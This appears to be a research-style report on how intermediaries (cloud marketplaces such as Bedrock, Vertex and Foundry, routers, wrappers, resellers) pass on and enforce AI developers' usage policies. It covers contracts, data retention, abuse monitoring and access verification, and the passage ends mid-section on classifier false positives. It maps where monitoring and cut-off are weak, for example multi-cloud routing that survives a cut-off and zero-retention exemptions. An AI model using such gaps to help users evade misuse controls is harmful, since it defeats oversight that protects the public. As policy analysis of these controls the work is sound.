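# Cloud marketplaces, app stores and resellers as enforcers of AI usage policies

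## Who stands between an AI developer and the person using its model?

An AI usage policy is a company's set of rules for how people may use its AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish one. These policies typically forbid using the models to help build weapons or commit fraud, and set conditions on sensitive uses such as medical advice. The company that trains the model and writes the rules is the model developer. When somebody uses the developer's own app, the developer can enforce its rules fairly directly, because it can check the person's conversations and close their account.

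Many people never use the developer's own app. A hospital may get Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through its existing contract with Amazon. A student may use a homework app whose maker pays OpenAI for access to a model and sells the app under its own name. The hospital and the student are end users, the people or organisations whose requests reach the model. Amazon and the app's maker are intermediaries, companies between developer and end user that pass on access to a model or to an app built on it. How much the developer's rules affect these end users in practice depends heavily on what the intermediary can see and is willing to do.

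### The kinds of intermediary

The largest intermediaries are cloud marketplaces, services through which a cloud provider sells access to many developers' models alongside its storage and computing. Examples include Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) and Microsoft Foundry. Customers often choose them for reasons that have little to do with the models. *Amazon Bedrock ‘Economics’ And AWS Cost Savings Fueling AI Workloads* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Ryan Ries of the cloud consultancy Mission Cloud on two such reasons. Companies can use Bedrock to meet spending commitments they have already made to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and the model runs inside a computing environment that auditors have already approved. Ries earns his living by moving clients onto Bedrock, but both reasons are plausible.

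Mission Cloud belongs to CDW, a large American reseller of other companies' technology. A reseller buys access and bills its own clients for it. A consultancy may do the same, or it may only advise a client that keeps its own AWS account. A consultancy that only advises can't cut off the client's access, as a reseller can.

A router, such as OpenRouter, forwards requests to many developers' models through one account and one interface, so a programmer can switch from Claude to Google's Gemini by changing a line of code. A wrapper is an app or service built on another company's model and sold under its own name, such as Khanmigo, a tutor that the education non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4. App stores, such as Apple's, distribute wrappers to phones but do not handle prompts. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face offer open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone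 can download and run. Once someone has downloaded a model, the site has no role in how it is used.

One company can hold several of these positions. Google develops Gemini, sells Claude on its cloud and runs an app store. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036. If Anthropic thought Amazon was policing Bedrock badly, it would be complaining to an investor and one of its main suppliers.

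### Who runs the machines

A cloud provider can sell the same AI model under two hosting arrangements. Under platform-run hosting, the cloud provider operates the computers that answer requests and holds the data. Under developer-run hosting, the customer still buys through the cloud provider, but the developer operates the service and holds the data.

Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, which Amazon runs, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude apps gateway* lists them as separate routes to the model. Google Cloud has offered the same choice since 23 October 2026, when *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced an Anthropic-managed option alongside the existing Google-managed one.

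Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* list only Bedrock and Vertex AI as platforms that the cloud provider hosts and manages. On those two, the technology Anthropic supplies gives it no access to a customer's instance, including the prompts and answers inside. Microsoft Foundry is not on the list, which suggests that Anthropic runs the service behind the Claude models sold there. However, Anthropic may designate some models as "Covered Models", and customers who use them agree that it may keep and review their inputs and outputs for safety, even on Bedrock or Vertex AI. This overrides any promise of zero data retention, under which nobody stores prompts and outputs after the model has answered.

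Customers such as hospitals may pay for Bedrock partly to avoid dealing directly with the developer. According to Haranas, Ries argues that buying directly from Anthropic or OpenAI sends data out of the environment the customer has already certified and adds a supplier to contract with and audit every year.

### How much use passes through intermediaries

The best public numbers come from Anthropic's preparations to go public. The company filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, after the press had seen a confidential draft. The yearly revenue below comes from Rijo. The revenue shares for 2023 to 2025 come from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language account of what Reuters found in the draft, and the 2026 share comes from EconoTimes. The last column is each year's revenue multiplied by its share.

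| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through cloud marketplaces | Implied sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | about $2.2 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion |

McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, says the 48% covers January–September instead. The revenue figures reported from the filing stop at the end of June, so the 48% more likely covers the first half of the year. Either way, the share more than quadrupled in two years and then levelled off at nearly half, while the underlying sums kept growing very fast.

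The share is probably higher among business customers who pay by use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that these customers supplied about $13.1 billion of the half-year's revenue. Assuming nearly all marketplace sales were to these customers, which seems likely, roughly 60% of Anthropic's pay-by-use business sales went through a cloud provider.

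OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret because it counts some partner sales differently from Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced two conflicting totals for OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year), $50 billion and $70 billion, to this difference. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. The $70 billion total was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method.

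If the missing $20 billion is the part that partners keep, sales through partners must have exceeded $20 billion, or more than a quarter of the $70 billion. The true share could be much higher. This estimate is rough because it relies on a total that OpenAI prepared for investors who wanted a comparison with its rival.

The choice of accounting method matters less for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company's finances who thought OpenAI's method would cut Anthropic's revenue by 6–10%. The prospectus figures are consistent with that estimate. According to 龙, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar that came through them in 2025, which totaled about $351 million, or slightly under 8% of Anthropic's revenue.

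The accounting rule for who counts as the seller depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the seller even when customers buy through a cloud provider. On Amazon's Bedrock, however, it ordinarily cannot see what customers type, so a company can evidently be the seller for accounting purposes without being able to monitor its customers. Amazon also collects the money for Bedrock sales. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, 60% of which was due to come through Amazon and Google.

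For anyone interested in enforcement, the revenue figures leave out a lot:

- They cover cloud marketplaces only. A wrapper or a router that buys straight from Anthropic counts as a direct customer, however many strangers it serves. McEachran reports that two unnamed customers each brought in 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. If either sells an app built on Claude, all of that app's users sit behind an intermediary and none of them show up in the 47%. For the share of Anthropic's revenue with some intermediary in the way, then, 47% is a minimum.
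- They don't separate Bedrock from Claude Platform on AWS, so they can't tell anyone how much use Anthropic is able to see.
- Dollars are a poor guide to people. A bank that runs its archive through Claude overnight may outspend a million students, and people on free plans pay nothing.
- Open-weight models that people run on their own machines bring in no revenue and leave no trace in these accounts.

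### One request and four means of enforcement

An enforcement point is a place in the chain where someone can detect a breach of the rules and stop it. How well a company can serve as one depends on four things: a **contract** with the party it wants to restrain, which gives it the right to act; **identity**, or knowing who that party is; **content**, or access to the text of prompts and answers; and **cut-off**, the practical power to stop the requests. Lacking one weakens the rest. For example, a company that reads an alarming prompt but knows only that it came from an account shared by ten thousand people must either ignore it or penalize all of them.

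Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks a tutoring app about the chemistry of cleaning products and, after some harmless answers, starts asking how to make a toxic gas in large amounts. The app's maker buys its models through a router, which buys Claude on Bedrock. Each of these arrangements is ordinary.

The company that makes the tutoring app has all four means. The student accepted its terms, signed up with an email address or a school login, and typed the question into its app. It can suspend this student without affecting others. But if the company is small, it may have nobody who would notice the conversation. The app store that delivered the app has a contract with the company and an account for the student, but it doesn't have the text of the conversation, and its main sanction is to remove the app for everyone.

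The router receives each request with the tutoring app's key, a secret string that identifies the customer to bill. Its contract is with the app's maker, and it can identify the student only if the app attaches a label, which may be just a number. The router processes the text to reformat it for whichever model will receive it, but it doesn't have to keep a copy. If it cancels the key, every student loses access to the tutor.

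Anthropic documents the same mechanism in gateway software that a company can run for its own programmers. Only the gateway holds the credential that the cloud provider recognises. Programmers sign in with their work accounts and get passes that expire after an hour by default. The gateway rejects requests for models that a programmer's group may not use, and it reports who used which model and how much, with fuller logs as an option. The company knows every user by name because they are its employees, whereas the operator of a commercial router can identify only the businesses that pay it, not those businesses' customers.

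Amazon, the next company in the chain, has a contract with the router and knows the router's AWS account. Amazon could check the text because its machines process it, but whether it does depends on its monitoring practices. If Amazon closed the account, it would cut off the tutoring app and every other app that reaches Bedrock through that router, most of which have done nothing wrong.

The last company is Anthropic, whose terms form part of an agreement with the marketplace customer, here the router. It therefore has a contract with a company two steps away from the student, but none with the app or the student. It doesn't have the text of the conversation unless the model is a Covered Model. It can end its agreement with the router, but Amazon runs the machines, so in practice Amazon would have to stop answering the router's requests. Anthropic still influences the answers through how it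 trained the model. If it taught Claude to refuse questions about making toxic gas, Claude will tend to refuse them on Amazon's computers too.

If the router moved from Bedrock to Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs, Anthropic would receive the student's messages and could decide on its own to stop answering. It would still see the router as a single customer, with the student's messages mixed in with those from every other app. To identify the student, Anthropic would have to ask the router's operator which app sent the request, then ask the app's operator which student wrote it.

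Cutting off access also works less well when the same model is sold in several places. Anthropic's gateway software can send requests to Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry or Anthropic itself, and can switch to another when one fails, without the programmers noticing. Companies want this for reliability, but a router built the same way, with accounts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, would lose little if only Amazon cut it off, because the student's next question would go to Google.

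## How do a developer's rules bind customers it never meets?

A contract normally binds only the parties who agreed to it, a principle that lawyers call privity. An agreement between Anthropic and a router therefore can't by itself create a duty for the student using a tutoring app further down the chain.

Developers use incorporation by reference and flow-down to bind customers they never meet. A contract incorporates a document by reference when it names the document and makes it part of the deal, so a customer who accepts a short agreement also accepts a long usage policy on a web page. A flow-down clause requires the company that accepts it, such as a reseller, to write the same rules into its contracts with its own customers.

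### How the policy reaches a cloud customer

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products. It expressly includes customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of products built on Claude. A company can't put strangers under a contract by describing them, so the policy binds these people only through contracts that refer to it.

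On Amazon Bedrock, the cloud customer does have a contract with the developer. AWS's licence terms page, *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, identifies Anthropic as the seller of Claude. Anyone who uses Claude there agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms (the version dated 18 August 2025), which incorporate the Usage Policy by reference. A hospital that has dealt only with Amazon therefore has a contract with Anthropic, quite possibly one that nobody at the hospital has read.

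The arrangement differs from model to model. Amazon is the seller of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the same page points to the licences that Alibaba published with them. Alibaba released the models under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that this licence leaves no legal room for restrictions on downstream use. If so, a customer who switches from Claude to Qwen on Bedrock no longer has to follow a developer's rules, only Amazon's.

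Anthropic's marketplace terms require Claude customers to obey the cloud provider's policies as well as Anthropic's own. The clause covers marketplaces in general, so it should apply on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry too. Where the two sets of policies overlap, the customer has to meet the stricter one.

The terms also let a customer use Claude to power products for its own customers, but not resell the service without Anthropic's express approval. The Usage Policy bans reselling or proxying Claude through unauthorised means. A tutoring app is plainly permitted, but a router that sells bare access to the model looks more like a reseller, and its operator would be unwise to proceed without approval.

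### What a customer owes for its users

Beyond the cloud customer, the developer depends on flow-down or something like it, and the companies word this duty quite differently.

Anthropic's March 2024 terms for Claude on Google's Vertex AI required customers to use "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their users followed its usage policy (Anthropic, 2024). Its January 2024 terms for direct customers had the same phrase. By August 2025, Anthropic's Bedrock terms no longer had that phrase, and instead the customer and its users "may only use" the service in compliance with the policy. Anthropic's terms for schools now use the later wording too.

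The newer wording is stricter about results. Under the 2024 terms, an app maker that took sensible precautions but was fooled by a determined user had still complied. The 2025 terms prohibit that user's request however careful the app maker was, and make the app maker, as the customer, responsible for all activity under its account. But the 2024 terms also required precautions, so an app maker with no rules or filters was in breach even if none of its users broke the rules. Under the newer wording, it is arguably compliant until one of them does. A court might well interpret the two clauses as more similar than this.

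Under the 1 May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, the customer "will not permit" end users to break OpenAI's policies. It's debatable whether a company permits something it never noticed, although the customer is separately responsible for everything that happens under its account. The copy of the agreement that the reseller Carahsoft offers uses the same verb. OpenAI uses firmer verbs for narrower duties. Its *Service terms* (2026) say customers "will ensure" that end users follow its technical documentation. They also include a true flow-down clause, under which customers who generate synthetic voices "must require" their end users to disclose that the speech is AI-generated.

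Among the developers, xAI, the maker of the Grok models, has the fullest flow-down clause, in its *Enterprise Customer Agreement* of April 2025. The customer must ensure that its own agreements with end users contain a use policy at least as protective as xAI's. The agreement creates no direct contract between xAI and those end users. If xAI lets the end users build products of their own, the people who use those products also count as end users. A customer that suspects a breach by an end user must promptly tell xAI in writing and help investigate, which may mean closing the account.

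Before cloud providers sold language models, they already made customers responsible for their end users' compliance. An older AWS customer agreement, filed with the US securities regulator, required customers to ensure that every end user complied and that their contracts with end users were consistent with Amazon's. AWS licence terms published by the Dutch company Fundaments contain a similar clause, which requires customers who learn of a violation to end that user's access immediately. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, the current AWS customer agreement treats customers as having taken any action they permit or facilitate.

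These clauses pass on duties under Amazon's agreement, but Anthropic's policy belongs to a separate contract between Anthropic and the customer. So Amazon's stronger provisions for binding end users don't clearly cover Anthropic's rules.

Google also uses "will ensure" in Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, where customers promise that their end users will generally use unfinished AI products only for testing. Resale can change who makes the promises. The *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, which cover a version of Google's cloud that runs disconnected from the internet, define "Customer" as the reseller whenever a partner resells the product. The reseller's clients are then bound only by their contracts with the reseller.

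AWS (2025) also has its own Responsible AI Policy, which covers other companies' models sold through AWS. The policy is in the last row of this comparison.

| Contract | Duty concerning end users | Information the customer owes | Power to cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Vertex AI, March 2024 | "Reasonable efforts" to ensure they comply | Cooperation with reasonable requests, including about identity and use | Anthropic may require Google to suspend the customer |
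| Anthropic's terms on AWS, August 2025 | Customer and users "may only use" Claude in compliance | Same as above | Anthropic may suspend the customer |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Customer "will not permit" violations | Accurate account details | OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend a user, then do so itself; it may also suspend the customer |
| xAI, April 2025 | Customer's own contracts must contain an equivalent policy | Prompt written notice of suspected breaches | xAI may suspend at once for material violations or suspected misuse |
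| AWS Responsible AI Policy, January 2025 | Customer may not "facilitate or allow" others' violations | Intended uses and compliance, on request | AWS may investigate and enforce |

The duty to answer questions matters most where the developer can't see the conversations. Under the 2024 Vertex terms, Anthropic received data on how much each customer used Claude, but not the content. It could ask about a strange surge, but would then have to rely on the answer of the customer it suspected. An audit right, which lets one party inspect the other's records or systems, would be stronger, but the trust-and-safety clauses in Anthropic's Bedrock terms don't include one. The audit clause in OpenAI's agreement instead lets a customer ask once a year for independent auditors' reports on OpenAI's security.

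The power to cut customers off is much broader. Anthropic can suspend a Bedrock customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the policy. It can also end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice, so it never has to prove a violation. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* allowed suspension for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, whereas the 2025 agreement allows it for any violation. OpenAI can also have a single end user suspended, which is more useful when one person misuses an otherwise legitimate app, provided that somebody can identify that person.

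The Bedrock terms are less explicit than the old Vertex terms about who carries out a suspension. The 2024 Vertex terms let Anthropic "require that Google suspend" a customer, while the Bedrock terms let Anthropic suspend a customer without mentioning Amazon. How quickly a suspension takes effect presumably depends on the agreement between Anthropic and Amazon.

### Tracking a person under three contracts

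Suppose a firm sells software to private investigators. An investigator enters a name, the software gathers that person's public posts and photos, and Claude on Bedrock works out where the person goes each day. The person knows nothing about it. Suppose also that all this is legal where the firm operates.

The firm's contract with Anthropic clearly prohibits its tool. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans tracking a person without their consent by monitoring their movements or online activities, including by analysing data already collected. The ban applies regardless of local law. The policy also bans building tools for such surveillance, so the firm is in breach even before any investigator uses the tool.

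The firm's contract with Amazon is looser. The Responsible AI Policy prohibits violating other people's privacy rights, "including unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification", so it seems to allow lawful tracking. If Amazon asked the firm how it was using Bedrock, the firm could answer truthfully and Amazon might find no violation of this policy.

The two contracts don't strictly conflict. Amazon allows the tracking but doesn't require it, so the firm can obey both companies by stopping. But Anthropic's rule is hard to enforce because Anthropic ordinarily can't see the text, and Amazon, which processes it, may have no such rule of its own.

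The remaining contract is between the firm and the investigators, and Anthropic's current Bedrock terms don't prescribe a use policy for it. The firm might write its own, link to Anthropic's, or do neither. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, uses links. Its customers agree to abide by its AI suppliers' terms, and it lists the policies of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, saying it is "obligated to notify you that they may apply". "May" is reasonable when several companies' models are involved, but an investigator given a notice like this would have to open four documents and guess which one governs the search.

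Another clause, which Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* found in three software contracts, binds the buyer to the most current version of Anthropic's commercial terms. That at least identifies a single set of rules. But the buyer makes the promise to the software company, and Anthropic could probably enforce it directly only if the contract gave it rights as a third-party beneficiary, an outsider the parties meant to benefit. The clause doesn't mention such rights. Anthropic's practical remedy is to cut off the software company, which also cuts off users who did nothing wrong.

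Other restrictions weaken in much the same way. Anthropic bans designing weapons or developing their targeting software, while the weapons rule in Amazon's AI policy covers only lethal functions without human authorisation or control. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical advice to an individual before the patient receives it, and the patient must know that AI was involved. Amazon asks for "appropriate human oversight", which leaves the customer to judge what is appropriate. Anthropic's own rules also vary, since it may agree tailored restrictions with some government customers.

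### When the developer changes the rules

Anthropic announced its current policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect five weeks later without requiring agreement from anyone downstream. Under the Bedrock terms, Anthropic can also change the contract itself by posting a new version, which normally takes effect after 30 days. A customer who objects can leave. Anthropic emails customers about changes to these documents, but the emails are unlikely to reach an investigator two contracts away from Anthropic.

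Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but some change what the policy allows or requires. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, and that journalism is no longer on the list of high-risk uses. The policy also gained rules for machines that Claude controls. If a machine could hurt someone, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it, and the machine must stop or hold a safe state if the connection drops.

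How such a change reaches end users depends on the intermediary's own terms. If they link to Anthropic's policy, the new rules apply at once, and an end user who clicked "agree" in June is now bound by different rules without having noticed. If the intermediary copied the policy into its terms in September, its customers are still under the old ban on vote targeting, and a warehouse using its robots has no contractual duty to make them stop when the connection fails. xAI's customers must keep their own policies at least as protective as xAI's, which xAI may update, so a single update can put every customer's policy out of date and create work for their lawyers.

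Buyers with enough leverage can refuse unexpected changes to the rules. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government bodies that buy through Carahsoft generally hold the Usage Policy fixed for the length of the current order, unless the buyer purchases more during that time or the law requires a change. Two organisations could therefore have been using the same model on the same day in November under different rules. Agencies also take on a risk by buying through a reseller, because the terms let Anthropic cut off an agency that has done nothing wrong if Carahsoft fails to pay, and Anthropic has no obligation to take the agency on as a direct customer afterwards.

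### Do the rules survive the journey?

Researchers have compared usage policies more often than they have checked compliance. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and treated them as legally binding, unlike the out-of-scope uses that developers list in a model's documentation. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared five companies. All five prohibit illegal activity and incitement to violence. Only Anthropic and OpenAI separately prohibit developing weapons, and only Anthropic separately prohibits compromising critical infrastructure. These differences are smaller than they look because much of this conduct is illegal and therefore already prohibited by all five, but a router that offers all five companies' models still has five sets of rules to pass on to the same customer.

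The most direct evidence on compliance comes from *Machine Learning in the Wild* (2026), which examined 45 open-source projects in areas that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. In 25 of them, the software used a model in potential violation of the provider's terms, usually because it automated something without a human check or worked in a field such as healthcare or finance where the terms restrict use. The apparent violations all involved proprietary models, most often GPT-4o and Gemini. They are only potential violations because the researchers looked for human review built into the software, and a clinic, for example, could still have a doctor check every answer.

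A developer's rules are harder to enforce on open-weight models, because the developer can't cut anyone off and has only its licence to rely on. Google's Gemma licence has a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to give the recipient a copy of the agreement, including its use restrictions (*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, 2025). The same study, which examined models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to become more permissive as people adapt one another's models.

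Restrictive licences rarely survive from a model to the applications that use it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.4% of code repositories kept the obligations of their models' machine-learning licences, which carry use restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) put the survival rate from model to application at 4.2%. Both studies rely on licence labels, however, and a programmer can put a permissive licence on their own code while still obeying the model's licence. The figures are therefore better evidence of whether downstream users receive notice of the rules than of how many people break them.

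Hosting platforms sometimes enforce a term written far up the chain. Hugging Face once removed a model adapted to sing in the voice of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face staff justified the removal by citing the licence of an underlying project, on the grounds that the model was serving political purposes. Whoever adapted the model was several steps removed from the people who wrote that licence, but Hugging Face could take the files down because it hosted them.

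## What can a cloud marketplace see, and what does it do about violations?

Hugging Face could enforce somebody else's licence because it held the files. A cloud provider that runs a model handles every prompt and answer, but how much of that text it checks and keeps depends on the model, the customer's contract and sometimes a setting the customer controls.

Marketplaces check requests with content filters and abuse monitoring. A content filter examines each request as it arrives and can block it. Abuse monitoring looks across a customer's prompts and outputs for rule violations, which the provider can then raise with the customer. Both rely on classifiers, programs that estimate what kind of harm a text involves and how certain that estimate is.

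### What the clouds keep

The Bedrock entries below come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and *Data retention*. The others come from Google Cloud and Microsoft documentation and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

| Model and marketplace | Text kept for abuse monitoring | Who may read it | Does the developer get it? | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | None | Nobody | No | Everyone, automatically |
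| OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Software only | No | Eligible customers who ask |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff | Google is the developer | Customers with a Master Agreement, by default |
| OpenAI's models on Foundry | Flagged text that needs human review | Authorised Microsoft staff | No | Approved customers, mostly large ones |
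| Claude on Foundry | Content that Anthropic's safety systems flag | Anthropic | Yes | Customers with zero data retention |

On Bedrock, AWS doesn't store the text of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, even if the customer sets its account to allow human review, because that setting permits storage only when a model's developer requires it. AWS can still run classifiers while the model answers. In April 2026, AWS described a system that assigned each request a type of harm and a confidence level, then looked for recurring problems in the scores. If a hospital's account scored high for violent content forty times in a week, AWS would see the scores but couldn't reread the requests to learn whether they contained threats or trauma notes.

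AWS makes an exception for images that appear to show child sexual abuse. It may block the request, keep the image to confirm what it is, and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Anthropic ordinarily can't see prompts on Bedrock because of how AWS installs the models. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software into an account that the Bedrock team owns, and developers can't access these accounts, according to AWS's *Data protection*. AWS's April rules allowed it to give developers anonymised classifier scores, but its November rules don't mention them. Anthropic might learn from such scores that fraud on Bedrock was rising, but not which customer to contact. Claude's Fable models are different because Anthropic requires AWS to keep their traffic for up to 30 days.

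For its own models, Google logs a customer's prompts only when its classifiers find something that needs investigating, but it can then keep them three times as long as AWS keeps flagged traffic. It logs all traffic to certain other developers' models that it classes as "Advanced AI". A hospital's everyday use of Claude Sonnet 5 on Google Cloud falls into neither category. Google says the monitoring it describes helps to enforce Anthropic's terms, so some of it presumably applies to Sonnet, but a customer would have to ask which part.

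Microsoft's process for the models it sells itself, including OpenAI's, has the most stages. A filter checks prompts and answers in real time. Any customer can adjust how severe content must be before the filter acts, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn it off. A separate system scores each customer's behaviour, giving more weight to frequent or severe harmful content and to signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Another AI model then rechecks a sample of the flagged text without storing it. If that model isn't confident enough, a Microsoft employee may read the text with a manager's approval.

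Researchers proposed this kind of pattern-watching before chatbots were common. In the 2020 paper *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, Seyyed Ahmad Javadi, Jennifer Cobbe, Jatinder Singh and colleagues considered how companies that rent out AI services, such as face recognition, might spot misuse from how customers used them. They also raised the legal problems of providers watching their own customers.

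How closely a company's requests are monitored therefore depends on the marketplace as well as the developer. For OpenAI's newest models, Google logs every request sent through Google Cloud, while AWS keeps only the Bedrock requests that a classifier flags.

### Claude on Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft confirmed in its announcement that Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor" for Claude on Foundry, so Anthropic runs the service and handles data on the customer's behalf.

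Customers can choose between Claude "hosted on Azure", Microsoft's cloud, and Claude "hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic runs both, although the first label sounds as though Microsoft runs the service. The choice affects where text is stored. With the Azure option, the content that Anthropic keeps for its own review stays on Azure, while classifier scores, account identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's systems.

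Microsoft still provides the address where customers send requests, and it collects their payments. It also gives Anthropic each customer's contact details and usage volume, which it discloses to customers when they sign up. So if Anthropic's classifiers flag a Foundry customer's text, Anthropic can read it and knows whom to contact.

Some customers dislike this arrangement. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted a Reddit user working with Dutch financial firms who said that a big Dutch bank had barred the use of Claude through Foundry because of it. One anonymous comment is weak evidence about banks generally, but the worry is understandable because the bank had a contract with Microsoft and would now be sending data to another company.

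When Microsoft itself hosts another developer's model, Microsoft is the data processor and doesn't share prompts with that developer. A customer who switches from Claude to one of these models in the same catalogue also changes who checks its requests, possibly without realising it.

### Who can opt out

Under zero data retention, a provider can still use a classifier to check each request while the model is answering it, and can still block the request. But the provider can't search past traffic, so if investigators learn in June how a fraud ring words its prompts, they can't check whether the same wording appeared in May.

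Microsoft lets some customers apply for modified abuse monitoring, under which it stores nothing for human review, but it warns that detection may then be less accurate. Automated review can continue, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again or risk losing access.

Large customers find it easier to opt out. Microsoft considers applications only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and Google automatically exempts customers with a Master Agreement. This makes some sense, because the provider knows a large customer well and the customer has a lot to lose. But large customers also tend to have the most users, any of whom could misuse the model. GitHub, whose coding assistant passes programmers' requests to several companies' models, has a zero data retention agreement with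 Anthropic and an exemption from Google's prompt logging. If one of its users asks for malware, GitHub may be the only company that could still find the request a week later.

Customers can also stop their own staff from giving up the exemption. On AWS, a bank's security team can require zero retention for every employee. A programmer at the bank who tries Claude Fable then gets an error, because that model won't run unless the customer allows storage and review.

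### Checks before a customer gets access

Most customers face few checks before using an ordinary model. Microsoft lets any Azure customer use the models it sells, except those it designates as Limited Access. Someone deploying Claude on Foundry for the first time accepts the marketplace terms and picks an industry from a list.

Stronger models come with more requirements for customers. In August, Google Cloud required customers of Claude Fable 5 to agree to a safety addendum and turn on sharing of prompts and answers with Anthropic. Customers on its standard online terms also had to answer questions about their company and how they planned to use the model.

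An applicant can lie on a form like this, but the answers still give the provider something to compare with later use. For example, questions about the control systems of power stations would look stranger coming from a customer that had described itself as a bakery.

Anthropic asks for evidence in its Cyber Verification Program. Claude's safeguards block some work that security professionals legitimately do, such as testing whether a flaw in a program can really be exploited, and the programme relaxes the safeguards for people who pass its checks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

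| Tier | Who can get it | What Anthropic checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks on systems, up to 75 users | The above, plus proof such as an accreditation, staff certifications or a redacted test report | Two weeks |
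| Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids, up to 25 users | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government | None |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check against an independent source, such as a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

Anthropic decides who gets access even when the sale goes through a cloud provider. The customer creates an Anthropic account, runs a command that proves it controls its AWS, Google or Microsoft account, and applies through Anthropic's portal. If Anthropic approves, the customer turns on its approved tier for each linked cloud account. AWS might be willing to sell to a contractor that works mainly for the police, but Anthropic is more cautious with such applicants because they are more likely to pass the abilities on. It also considers whether a government could force an applicant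 to hand over its access.

Approval covers a company's work on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use the relaxed model for clients needs separate permission, which Anthropic doesn't yet give for products that let clients prompt the model themselves. This prevents an approved company from passing the relaxed model on to people Anthropic hasn't checked.

Anthropic requires members of the programme to let their data be stored so that it can catch misuse, and it wants people to be able to review automated flags. According to Anthropic, Bedrock doesn't yet support that review. AWS does describe human review of flagged Fable traffic, but the programme relaxes safeguards on Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models. For now, then, the only Bedrock customers who can join are those with an exemption from data retention. The exemption requires approval, so these customers have passed some check,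 but the rule shuts out customers who are willing to be monitored and would be easiest to supervise.

Anthropic is setting up a similar programme for biology. Its Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers could also help someone do harm. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the programme, created with the US government, had enrolled its first participants. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls it the Life Sciences Verification Program and says it is open by invitation only. Cloud providers presumably have no more say over those invitations than over cyber approvals.

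### Why most flags are wrong

Abuse is rare, so even a very good classifier is hard to use. In a hypothetical example, a marketplace handles 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its classifier catches 99% of the abusive requests and flags only 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,995 | 9,949,005 | 9,999,000 |
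| Total | 50,985 | 9,949,015 | 10,000,000 |

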